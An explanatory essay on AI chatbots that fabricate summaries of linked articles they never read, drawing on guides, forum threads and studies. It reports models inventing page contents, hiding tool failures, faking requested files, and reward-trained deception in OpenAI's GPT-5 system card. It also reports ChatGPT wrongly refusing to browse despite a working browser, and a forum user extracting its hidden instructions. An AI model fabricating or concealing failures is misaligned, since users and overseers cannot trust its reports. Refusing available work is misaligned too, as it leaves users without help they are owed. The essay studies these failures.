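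Suppose a link contains the words "council-votes-on-stadium-plan," and a reader thinks the council is equally likely to have approved or rejected the plan. An assistant without the article writes that the council approved it 70% of the time, regardless of the real result. When the reader sees a summary reporting approval, the probability that the council approved the plan is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5

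The summary has told the reader nothing about the vote. If the assistant has the article and reports the result correctly 95% of the time, the probability is instead

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

A general warning about mistakes encourages readers to think they have a useful summary that might contain errors. Readers whose chatbot couldn't browse often had a summary of a page it had never opened.

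Lau told readers to "fact check, fact check, fact check," but checking claims elsewhere doesn't show whether they came from the article. Some of ChatGPT's extra iPhone tips, for example, may have been true even though they weren't in the article. Fact-checking also doesn't show what a summary leaves out.

Comparing the summary with the article works, but it takes up the time the reader hoped to save. Digital Trends and Jones both recommended reading the full article, Jones before even asking for the summary. This advice was safe, but it left little point in using ChatGPT to choose what to read.

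The University of Calgary's student handout *Summarizing with AI* has a better warning. It says that a link doesn't necessarily give the AI access to the article, and that without an attached file the AI may rely on its training data and "completely fabricate the rest." It recommends attaching the file.

### A competitor's link in the prompt

Search marketers had a commercial reason to give ChatGPT links. They work in search engine optimization (SEO), getting clients' pages to appear above competing pages in search results. Cemper's company, AIPRM, supplied prompt templates for ChatGPT. With one of them, "Outrank Article," the user entered the address of a competitor's article and ChatGPT wrote a new article meant to rank above it.

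Cemper knew that ChatGPT wouldn't visit the address, or "crawl" it, as marketers say. He argued that good content didn't require crawling and that nobody had promised it. He noted that ChatGPT sometimes told users it couldn't crawl the internet, yet some still swore that it did, because the results were so good.

He doesn't quote the template, which makes the claim about promises hard to judge. PromptBase's *Google SEO optimised articles*, a similar template for GPT-3.5 with no known connection to his company, gives an idea of what buyers saw. The prompt includes the words "I give you the URL," followed by a space for the address of an article "that we need to outrank in Google." This doesn't explicitly promise that ChatGPT will open the link, but buyers would naturally assume that it needed the address to read the article. The sample output is a long, general essay on brand authenticity,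 with no sign of what the rival article contained.

Whether crawling was necessary depends on the task. Cemper was probably right that it wasn't for a general article about folding mattresses, since the subject changes slowly and ChatGPT had learned plenty about it. But then the link was hardly necessary either, because a user could have typed "folding mattresses."

Someone could test this by generating several articles from the full link, several from the words in its slug, and several from an uninformative address for the same page. If the slug words alone worked as well as the full link, and the uninformative address did badly, ChatGPT was probably just using the words in the link. Cemper found that links worked "surprisingly well" but reported no such comparison.

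The defense is weaker for the task the template is named after, because a writer trying to improve on a particular article needs to know what it covers, what it leaves out and what is out of date. The article's web address contains almost none of this information. ChatGPT might have been trained on an old version of the article, but marketers wanted to compete with the current one. Cemper accepted that ChatGPT was the wrong tool for current information, such as the winner of a washing machine test in January 2023.

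AIPRM later listed "Live Crawling" among its premium features, describing it as a way to build prompts that visit specific addresses for "more targeted" research. The older template could still have produced usable articles, but the company evidently thought some customers would pay for live crawling, even though its founder had said they often didn't need it.

Unlike a summary, the new article this template produced did not claim to describe the competitor's article, so a marketer could judge most of it by reading it. The template was misleading in suggesting that ChatGPT had studied the competition.

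Other marketers wanted ChatGPT to inspect their own websites. Hobo's *Can Chatgpt do your SEO?* (July 2023) warned that ChatGPT couldn't do this and was "effectively emulating the function you think it is doing."

Król, Jaworska and Goshchynska (2024), in *SEO auditing using large language models as a key university marketing strategy*, saw something similar when they asked several assistants to audit the website of their university in Kraków. ChatGPT gave generic recommendations, and Microsoft's Copilot listed what an auditor should inspect. Perplexity first declined, but when the researchers asked for the site's main errors, it listed problems the site "may" have. A specialized SEO tool inside ChatGPT reported that the site's robots.txt file had blocked it, then described the university in almost the same words as ordinary ChatGPT. Because the assistants differed in their access to the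 web and the site blocked some automated visitors, the study can't show which assistant was most likely to invent results when it had only an address.

### What people think happens when they ask

A later survey helps explain why the instruction to paste a link seemed reasonable. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults about AI, including what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzed the survey data.

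| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, using learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer written by a person | 6% |

Regular users did no better than the public as a whole. Of these users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose the correct answer. Both figures differed from the public's by much less than the survey's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Regular use apparently doesn't teach people how chatbots work.

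Only 51% of respondents knew that an AI "hallucination" meant made-up information. Another 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind. Some of Jones's readers may not have understood her 2023 warning that ChatGPT might "hallucinate" an article.

Anyone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers will naturally expect it to open a link. But the survey had no question about links, and it took place more than two years after most of these guides appeared. By 2025, ChatGPT could also search the web, so respondents who thought it looked things up were partly right, even if it didn't retrieve exact answers from a database. The widespread misunderstanding found in the survey fits the earlier confusion, but the survey doesn't measure how many people in 2023 believed that ChatGPT read their links.

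There is good evidence from 2023 that people were confused, including the original ZDNET guide, the Air Force digest and the marketers who insisted that ChatGPT crawled their pages. Evidence of harm is much harder to find. The digest doesn't record anyone in the Air Force relying on a fabricated summary, and Jones was testing ChatGPT when she caught the Lemon8 mistake. GeeksforGeeks mentioned lawyers whose work included fake legal research from ChatGPT, but didn't connect that case with links. Other people may have acted on fabricated summaries without knowing it, since they would have had to read the original article to notice.

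## Bard and other assistants given links

Bard's summaries of linked pages are harder to judge than those of ChatGPT without browsing, because Bard ran searches that users couldn't see. Willison noticed this on Bard's first day.

In the notation used earlier for ChatGPT, a reply has probability P(y | x) without the page and P(y | x, d) with the page's text. Bard adds a third case,

P(y | x, s)

where s is whatever a search returned. That might be a headline and a sentence or two from the page, or other sites' coverage of the same subject. A summary based on s can be accurate and up to date even if Bard never received the article.

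In *Three things about Google Bard*, Tay (2023), a university librarian in Singapore, at first thought Bard worked like ChatGPT, because it showed no sign of searching and rarely cited a source. Tay then confirmed that Bard searched by asking about the latest earthquake in Japan. Bard gave the correct time of one that had happened only a few hours earlier, which it almost certainly hadn't learned in training.

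Bard did worse on Tay's other test, which asked whether the university's library had a certain book about North Korea. Bard found and linked to the catalog record, but claimed that the library had the book in hardcover, as an ebook and as an audiobook, when it had only the hardcover. Other versions of the reply could include the wrong author, location or call number. These tests were informal, but they show that Bard could find the right page and still make up details about it.

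### What Google said about links

Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), suggested that Bard mostly worked without the web. It called Bard "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model). To check a reply, users could click "Google it," which opened Google Search in a new tab. The announcement didn't mention opening links that users pasted.

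Google later explained Bard's citations in its FAQ. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Bard Won't Link To Sources Too Often* (2023) quotes Google's rule that Bard cited a web page if it quoted the page at length. A reply without citations could therefore still draw on a web page.

Google's *출시 노트* (2025), a Korean edition of Bard's public release notes with the 2023 entries in English, lists many new sources of information. In September 2023, Bard gained access to Maps, YouTube, Hotels and Flights, and users could let it read their Gmail, Docs and Drive files. In November, it began to process the content of some YouTube videos. None of the 2023 entries announces that Bard can open a web link.

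This is only weak evidence that it couldn't. The log began on April 10, almost three weeks after Bard opened, so it wouldn't include abilities Bard had at launch. The log also has no entry for Bard's ordinary web searches, which Tay's earthquake test shows were real.

On May 15, in an entry that was easy to misread, Google announced better summaries, which it said would help people "get the gist of a topic quickly." Schoon, in *Latest Google Bard update improves summaries and sourcing*, told readers they could now ask Bard to summarize a specific article. Google had promised only summaries of topics, which Bard could write without opening any particular page.

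The same update added numbered citations, but these didn't prove that Bard had just read the pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard Now Shows Citations Like Bing Chat* (2023) describes one that led to a 404 error. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had last saved the page about a year and a half earlier. Bard might have used an old stored copy or text from its training data, but it couldn't have fetched the live page. In September, Google cautioned that the links supplied by a fact-checking feature did not necessarily inform Bard's original response.

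Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, was also cautious, saying in July that Bard was not the place to search for specific information (Prakash, 2023, *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*).

Even a website's records might not have shown what Bard had read. *Google’s (still) doesn’t see your live page*, by the search marketing agency Dejan, reports that Gemini, Bard's successor, uses Google's stored copy of a page when a user gives it a link. That would explain an April 2026 test, reproduced on Qiksolve, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity requested a page from the tester's server but Gemini did not. Neither test establishes whether Bard already worked this way in 2023.

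### Two writers ask about their own work

In *Have You Tried Bard Yet?*, posted on April 5, 2023, the blogger Proprov (2023) was delighted with Bard's opinion of a linked article. Proprov had asked how well the article, the blog's latest, would rank in Google's search results. Bard replied that it explained how to design a blog that people would love and follow. Bard praised the writing and said the article covered choosing a topic, creating good content and promoting the blog. It then recommended making the article longer and adding more keywords and more links, both to the blogger's own pages and to other sites.

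The post doesn't give the article's title or address, and Proprov never says whether Bard described the article correctly. Proprov was "definitely impressed," which suggests that Bard at least got the subject right, since most writers would notice a review of the wrong article. But Bard could have learned the subject from a descriptive address without opening the page.

The rest of the reply would suit almost any article about blogging. The reply's most specific claim was that the article was "only about 1,500 words long." Proprov could have checked this with a word count, though 1,500 words is also a sensible guess for a blog post. Bard could equally have read the article, searched for it or guessed, so we can learn very little from the reply about how Bard handled links.

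An electronics hobbyist was much less impressed after asking Bard to summarize three pieces from a website for hardware projects. The hobbyist gave Bard the titles, the name of the site and, for at least one piece, the author's username. Bard said "The Money Bomb" was about a fundraising technique used by the Obama campaign. This was a reasonable guess from the title, because a "money bomb" is a burst of political donations over a short period.

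The real project was a humorous entry in a science fiction contest. It applied terms from nuclear physics, such as "critical mass," to personal finance, and involved using a wormhole to collect diamond from the cores of dead stars. Its tagline promised a "Million Dollar Payday," so even the top of the page should have shown Bard that the project wasn't about election campaigns.

Bard's summary of "Computer Motivator" described a program that set goals, tracked progress and gave out rewards. According to the summary, the author had built a prototype and was improving the user interface. The hobbyist thought the imaginary program sounded interesting, but said Bard still had no idea what the article was about.

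This is better evidence than Proprov's because the hobbyist knew what the pages contained and explained how Bard had gotten one of them wrong. Both summaries look like guesses from the titles. However, the hobbyist supplied no links, so Bard may have searched for the projects and failed to find them. The exchange shows that Bard could invent a page's contents from its title, but it doesn't show what Bard would have done with a link.

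### TechRepublic's three chatbots

In July 2023, four days after OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's browsing, the technology site TechRepublic published *3 Free Ways to Get an AI Summary* (Wolber, 2023), which recommended Bard, Perplexity and Pi for summarizing links. Wolber chose them because they were free, worked in any modern browser and could summarize articles and PDFs on the web. Perplexity is a search engine that writes answers and cites its sources, and Pi is a chatbot with a deliberately plain, conversational style.

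This advice was safer than telling people to paste links into ChatGPT, because Bard and Perplexity could at least search the web. Wolber argued that chatbots tend to summarize fairly well because summarizing only reduces a text to its main points, but that is true only if the chatbot has the text.

Wolber's examples were reports on AI from Stanford, the Pew Research Center and McKinsey. Reports from organizations this prominent usually get news coverage, so a chatbot could write a good summary from search results without opening the reports. Wolber called Pi's summaries brief and accurate and said Bard usually covered the core concepts, but he didn't compare any of the summaries with the reports.

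Perplexity's numbered sources at least gave readers something to check. In Wolber's example, the first citation follows the phrase "digital life by 2035," which looks like part of a report's title, so it isn't good evidence that Perplexity had read past the title. The Associated Press later found that one of Perplexity's features invented quotations from real people (O'Brien, 2024, *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*). The AP wasn't testing links, but its finding is a good reason not to trust a summary just because the assistant can search.

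Wolber also noticed that punctuation could affect how Bard responded to a link. A link worked best directly after "TLDR:" with no space. If the user added a space or left out the colon, Bard might reply that it supported only certain languages. A tester could easily mistake this failure for evidence about whether Bard could open the page.

A less optimistic newsletter from the same summer, Everyday AI's *AI Chatbots are lying about the internet!*, compared ChatGPT, Bard, Bing, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude 2. It found that only ChatGPT with a web plugin could consistently read the articles it was sent. According to the newsletter, most of the others searched for keywords from the address instead.

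Bing had used search results to summarize Willison's invented Taylor Swift link, and Bard may have done the same with Wolber's links instead of reading the reports. The newsletter's explanation is plausible, but it gives no scores or sample replies, and the same issue promoted a giveaway of ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. There isn't enough detail to choose confidently between its account of Bard and Wolber's.

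### Asking for the top five headlines

Researchers at Oxford ran a much more systematic test in early 2024. For the Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’*, they asked Bard and ChatGPT for the five top headlines "now" from a named news site, giving its address. They used ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version with GPT-4 and web access. They took screenshots of each homepage at the same time to compare the answers with the real headlines.

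The study covered the 15 most widely used online news outlets in each of ten countries. The researchers translated the prompt into the local language and repeated the test in three consecutive weeks, from January 22 to February 9. This gave them

5 headlines × 15 outlets × 10 countries × 3 weeks × 2 chatbots = 4,500 headline requests

or 2,250 for each chatbot. Bard supplied no headlines for 95% of its requests, almost always because it replied with some version of "I'm unable to." ChatGPT supplied none for 54%. Only 3% of the requests to Bard and 8% of those to ChatGPT produced a current top story.

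Bard answered so rarely that the researchers didn't analyze its mistakes in detail. It still seems to have been more accurate than ChatGPT when it did answer. About three fifths of its headlines matched a top story (3% out of 5%), compared with about one sixth of ChatGPT's (8% out of 46%). But Bard's 5% is only about 110 headlines, and rounding alone could change the three-fifths figure by more than ten percentage points.

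For ChatGPT, the researchers traced the remaining headlines in seven of the countries.

| Result of a headline request to ChatGPT | Share |
|---|---|
| No headlines, usually with a message that it couldn't access the site | 52% |
| A current top story | 10% |
| A real story from the right site, but old or not prominent enough | 30% |
| A real story found only on another site | 3% |
| A headline too vague to match with any story | 3% |
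| Missing, because ChatGPT listed fewer than five | 2% |

The most common mistake was to give a real story that wasn't currently at the top of the page, sometimes one that was months or even years old. One vague headline, "Politics: Articles discuss various political issues," was useless but unlikely to mislead anyone. The researchers found no headline that was convincing and specific but fictitious, so ChatGPT hadn't hallucinated by the narrowest definition they discussed.

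ChatGPT returned no headlines for 86% of requests involving sites that blocked it, compared with 20% for other sites. When it couldn't reach a site, it usually said so instead of making up news. Even for sites that didn't block it, only 20% of requests produced a current top story.

These results don't show how often either chatbot would have invented an article summary. A homepage address names the outlet but has no slug, so the model has little to build a story from. A recalled story also doesn't answer a request for headlines "now". A link with a descriptive slug is much more likely to prompt an invented answer, so a chatbot that refused to give headlines might still have invented a summary of an article.

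The refusals are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggested that Google and OpenAI might have chosen to make their chatbots cautious about news, so Bard may sometimes have refused even when it could get the headlines. Bard was also more likely to answer when the site's address didn't begin with "www." The share of ChatGPT requests that produced no headlines rose by about 15 percentage points between the first and second weeks of the study.

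### Claude's guesses and refusals

The evidence that early versions of Claude invented summaries is thin. Everyday AI reported that Claude 2 "now tells you it can't read links," apparently in contrast to earlier versions that made things up. But the sentence is garbled, and its literal meaning is that Claude previously didn't invent anything. The newsletter also gives no example from an earlier version. Its claim that Claude 2 refused is clearer, but it doesn't give the number of links tested.

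A test by WIRED in June 2024 is more informative because the magazine knew what the article contained. *Perplexity plagiarizes Wired story about Perplexity* (Roush, 2024) reports that Tim Marchman asked three chatbots about a story WIRED had just published. Perplexity produced a 287-word summary that closely followed the story's conclusions and evidence. ChatGPT and Claude guessed what the story was about, but both said they didn't have access to it.

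Marchman's account covers only one story, so it doesn't establish how ChatGPT or Claude would respond to other articles. But their replies are a useful alternative to a flat refusal. Readers could use the guesses to decide whether to look up the story, and they knew from the note about access that they still had to read it. Without that note, the guesses could have passed for summaries.

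## One link in two versions of GPT-4, and a blocked page in 2024

In autumn 2023, a member of OpenAI's developer forum gave the same news link to two versions of GPT-4. The older one made up a story, and the newer one replied that it couldn't open links. The comparison appears in a thread whose title begins *I do not know how to ask the beloved AI Agent*, started by a user struggling to get ChatGPT to browse the web.

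The link led to news of the Halloween disaster in Seoul on October 29, 2022. The older version, gpt-4-0314, wrote that a ventilation grate had collapsed at a nightclub during a Halloween party, killing at least eight people. It added that authorities were investigating and had released no further details. The then-current GPT-4 apologized, said it was "unable to access or browse the internet," and offered to write an overview if the user supplied the main points.

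The real disaster was a crowd surge in Itaewon, a nightlife district that about 100,000 people visited that night. Michigan Public (2022) reported the next day that at least 153 people had died and 133 others were injured. By Monday the toll had reached 154, according to DW's *S. Korea: Survivors recall deadly Halloween crowd crush* (2022). The invented summary had the city, the holiday and the fact of deaths right, but its cause was wrong and its death toll was about a nineteenth of the real one.

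The older model almost certainly didn't recall the article, because GPT-4's training data ended about a year before the disaster. The forum member concluded that it had made up the story from the text of the URL. The thread displays only the link's label, "October 29 Seoul Halloween news," so we don't know whether the URL mentioned any deaths. The grate may have come from a real accident in October 2014, when one collapsed under people watching an outdoor concert in Seongnam, near Seoul, and 16 of them died.

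### Two snapshots and one link

The name gpt-4-0314 refers to a snapshot from March 14, 2023. OpenAI let developers keep using it after newer versions came out, so the forum member could compare the old and new models.

This comparison is better evidence of a change in training than two unrelated chats would be. If one person got an invented summary from ChatGPT in March and another got a refusal in September, the difference could come from the link, the wording of the request, the earlier messages, OpenAI's hidden instructions or whether browsing was switched on. The forum member used the same link and apparently the same request, which leaves fewer explanations besides the model itself. But the thread doesn't include the settings or hidden instructions for either test, so those may have differed.

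Chance could also explain the difference, because the thread has only one reply from each version. GPT-4 had given mixed replies to Willison's links in March, so the older version might have refused the Seoul link on another attempt. If both versions were equally likely to refuse the link, this pattern could still appear up to one time in four, as with Willison's two links that differed only in the year. If the March version never refused the link and the newer one always did, the pattern would be certain, but that is only four times its highest probability with no change.

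The forum member believed the new model refused because OpenAI had added fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to stop its models from inventing articles, and the model had learned a stock denial. This is plausible, and the refusal does mention URLs and web pages specifically. But it was the member's inference, and the thread contains no statement from OpenAI.

OpenAI might instead have made GPT-4 more cautious about anything it couldn't do. Asking both versions for the current time or today's weather could have tested this. If the newer version also refused these requests much more often than the older one, the change probably wasn't specific to links.

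The same thread suggests that the newer GPT-4 didn't refuse every link. In the forum member's example, a March snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently thought that tiktoken, OpenAI's library for counting tokens, was related to TikTok. The newer GPT-4 described the library correctly without using the internet. Its answer began "The repository at," followed by the link, so a reader could easily have thought that GPT-4 had visited the page.

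### Refusing with a working browser

The person who started the thread had the opposite problem. Browsing was just returning to ChatGPT, but it kept declining to browse. In one reply it claimed not to have "the capability to directly visit links" and asked the user to paste in the text. Later in the same conversation, the user complained and then pasted a link to the GitHub page of ComfyUI, an image-generation program. This time ChatGPT displayed "Finished browsing" and reported that it had accessed the page.

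The forum member blamed a conflict between the model's training to say it had no web access and the browsing tool that OpenAI had since added. The model could use the tool, but it could also say it had no web access, as it had learned to do before it had the tool.

ChatGPT's hidden instructions support part of this account. A participant in the thread got ChatGPT to print them on a phone on September 27 and on a computer on September 29. Both printouts list a function that opens a given URL. ChatGPT could have invented the instructions, but the two printouts match almost word for word, so they are probably genuine.

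The instructions also help explain why ChatGPT was unhelpful even after it had opened a page. They limited summaries to 80 words and had ChatGPT direct people to the source instead of repeating its content. The user who started the thread had complained that ChatGPT would browse, then recommend visiting the page.

Training a model to refuse links can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The two rates are

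P(invented summary | page unavailable)

P(denial | page available)

A model that refuses every link gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. To do well on both, a model has to try the browser when it has one and base its answer on what the browser returns. Giving the model a link is a better test than asking "Can you open links?", since ChatGPT could say no even with a working browser.

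### The Verge's robots.txt file

By the following spring, paying users had been able to browse the web with ChatGPT for months, but it could still invent a summary if a site blocked its browser.

That May, Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted in a link to one of his own articles and asked for a summary. According to Willison, who wrote about it on May 24, ChatGPT was using GPT-4o and made up the entire summary. The Verge's robots.txt file contained these lines:

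```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file is a plain text file at the top level of a website that well-behaved automated visitors read before requesting anything else. The first line names a visitor, here ChatGPT's browser, and the second gives the part of the site it should avoid. Every path on a site starts with a slash, so "/" covers the whole site.

The file is only a request, so the server would still send the article to a program that ignored the rule. The rule doesn't affect people using ordinary web browsers, so Patel could still read his article even if ChatGPT's browser followed the rule and couldn't.

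A robots.txt rule for one bot doesn't apply to others, even when the same company runs them. Plagiarism Today's *ChatGPT Ignores Robots.txt, Rehashes My Column* (2025) reports that the site blocked GPTBot, another of OpenAI's bots, in August 2023. Nearly two years later, the free version of ChatGPT rewrote one of the site's columns and presented it as an answer. The article treats this as a violation of the block, but the file barred only GPTBot, so ChatGPT could have fetched the column under another name without breaking the rule.

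In Patel's case, ChatGPT had a browser but the site blocked it, whereas the ChatGPT of early 2023 had no browser. The summaries look alike because in both cases the model never received the page's text. It had the address and could continue the conversation from that.

There may have been one difference inside the prompt. When a fetch fails, the software can give the model an error message, e, which makes the probability of the reply

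P(y | x, e)

A model that receives such an error message has enough information to report the problem. Willison's account doesn't establish whether GPT-4o received one. It might have received an error and ignored it, or it might never have tried to open the article, in which case its reply had probability P(y | x), as in 2023.

The cause affects what a user can do about the problem. In 2023, a subscriber might have solved it by switching on browsing. That would not have helped with The Verge, but pasting in the article would have worked in both cases.

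Willison thought ChatGPT should have said that it couldn't access the URL. It usually did so with blocked homepages in the Reuters Institute's test earlier that year, but Patel's link presumably had a descriptive slug that ChatGPT could base a summary on. His report covers only one article, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT invented summaries of blocked pages.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

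OpenAI later reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that earlier models would make up information when a tool such as a web browser was unreliable. While training GPT-5, the company disabled tools or made them return errors, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish the task.

The card suggests that models can learn to deceive because a convincing false answer may fool the grader and earn a high reward. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an answer that looks right and 0 for an admission of failure. An invented answer that fools the grader with probability *q* earns *q* points on average, so training favors inventing whenever *q* is above zero. If an admission instead earns *a* points, training favors admitting failure when *a* > *q*.

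OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, its earlier reasoning model, on tasks that required a browsing tool when the tool was broken. It classified 11% of GPT-5's answers as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. In another test, OpenAI asked questions about charts but removed the images, which is much like asking about a page and supplying only its address. The rate was 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3.

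These are large improvements, but OpenAI tested its own model on the kinds of failure it had trained the model to handle. The results don't show how well the training carried over to other situations, and they don't include a failure rate for pasted links.

OpenAI's tests without web access show that a model can decline more often without losing many correct answers. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left about half unanswered. The full-size reasoning model improved much less, with 40% wrong answers compared with 46% for o3.

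An independent test was less favorable to GPT-5. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to find a document online, download it, save it under a given name and then do another task, which often depended on the document's contents. The models had a working search tool but no way to download anything, and the document existed in only some of the tasks. A model failed if it neither reported the problem nor disclosed the real source of its information.

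| Model | Hid the failure when the document existed | Hid the failure when it didn't exist | Faked the file when it didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 72.1% | 60.7% | 45.0% |

GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document didn't exist, but usually concealed it when it failed to download a document that did exist. Patel's case is closer to the second, since his article was online and only ChatGPT's browser had trouble with it. GPT-5 also judged all 11 models, including itself, so its scores call for some caution.

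The researchers suspected that hints about a document's contents might encourage models to fake it, much as a descriptive web address makes an article easier to invent. They removed the hints and retested three of the models, but the rates hardly changed. One model faked the file 52.5% of the time with hints and 53.8% without. If links work the same way, an uninformative address might make a fabricated summary less convincing but not much less likely.

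Clear instructions helped more. In tasks with files that the models couldn't read or that didn't contain the answer, the researchers told the models not to guess and to report any problems. The share of hidden failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for one model, from 77.5% to 30.0% for another, and from 83.3% to 50.0% for a third. It might be worth adding a similar sentence after a pasted link, but a reader still couldn't rely on it.

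Guo and colleagues think part of the problem is that a tool's error message reaches the model as ordinary text, with no clear instruction about what to do next. The model can then continue as if the error were minor. This could explain a summary like Patel's, if ChatGPT received an error at all.

None of these tests used pasted links to articles. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies requests that models can't fulfill, such as listing the most-watched movies on Netflix right now, but its examples don't include pasted links to articles either. The rates are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a chatbot would invent an article.

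### Pages that load without the article

An assistant can also fail to get the article without receiving an error. When a program requests a page, the server replies with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page or 200 for a successful request. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, November 2026) reports how often a reply with code 200 didn't contain the page's main content.

Zhang requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that didn't run scripts, and 60.2% came back with code 200. An automated check found that 20.9% of those were unusable. Some were empty frames with "Loading" in place of the content, and others were bot checks, error messages or partial pages. A closer review of a sample lowered the estimated share of unusable pages in one portion of the data from 25.5% to 20.0%, which suggests that the automated check was somewhat too strict.

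The Verge's block would not count as a silent failure, because Zhang treats a robots.txt exclusion as an open one. Silent failures may be harder for an assistant to handle, because its software reports success and passes along a menu and a copyright notice. The address may again be the best clue to the article's content. Zhang measured only what the servers returned, not what a model would write from it.

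The study also found a problem with using altered links to test assistants. Zhang requested random, nonexistent paths on each site, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned status code 200, which signals success. Some sent their homepage. A tester who adds "-sky" to an address and checks only the status code could wrongly conclude that the link still works, and an assistant could summarize the homepage as though it were the article.

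Opening every page in a full browser, which runs scripts, recovers some of the missing text, but the typical page took 19.7 seconds that way, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple request. Zhang found that software could catch most of the unusable replies more quickly by flagging any page that had fewer than 930 characters of text, redirected to the homepage, or closely resembled the site's reply to a nonexistent address. Together, these checks caught 86% of the unusable replies in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.
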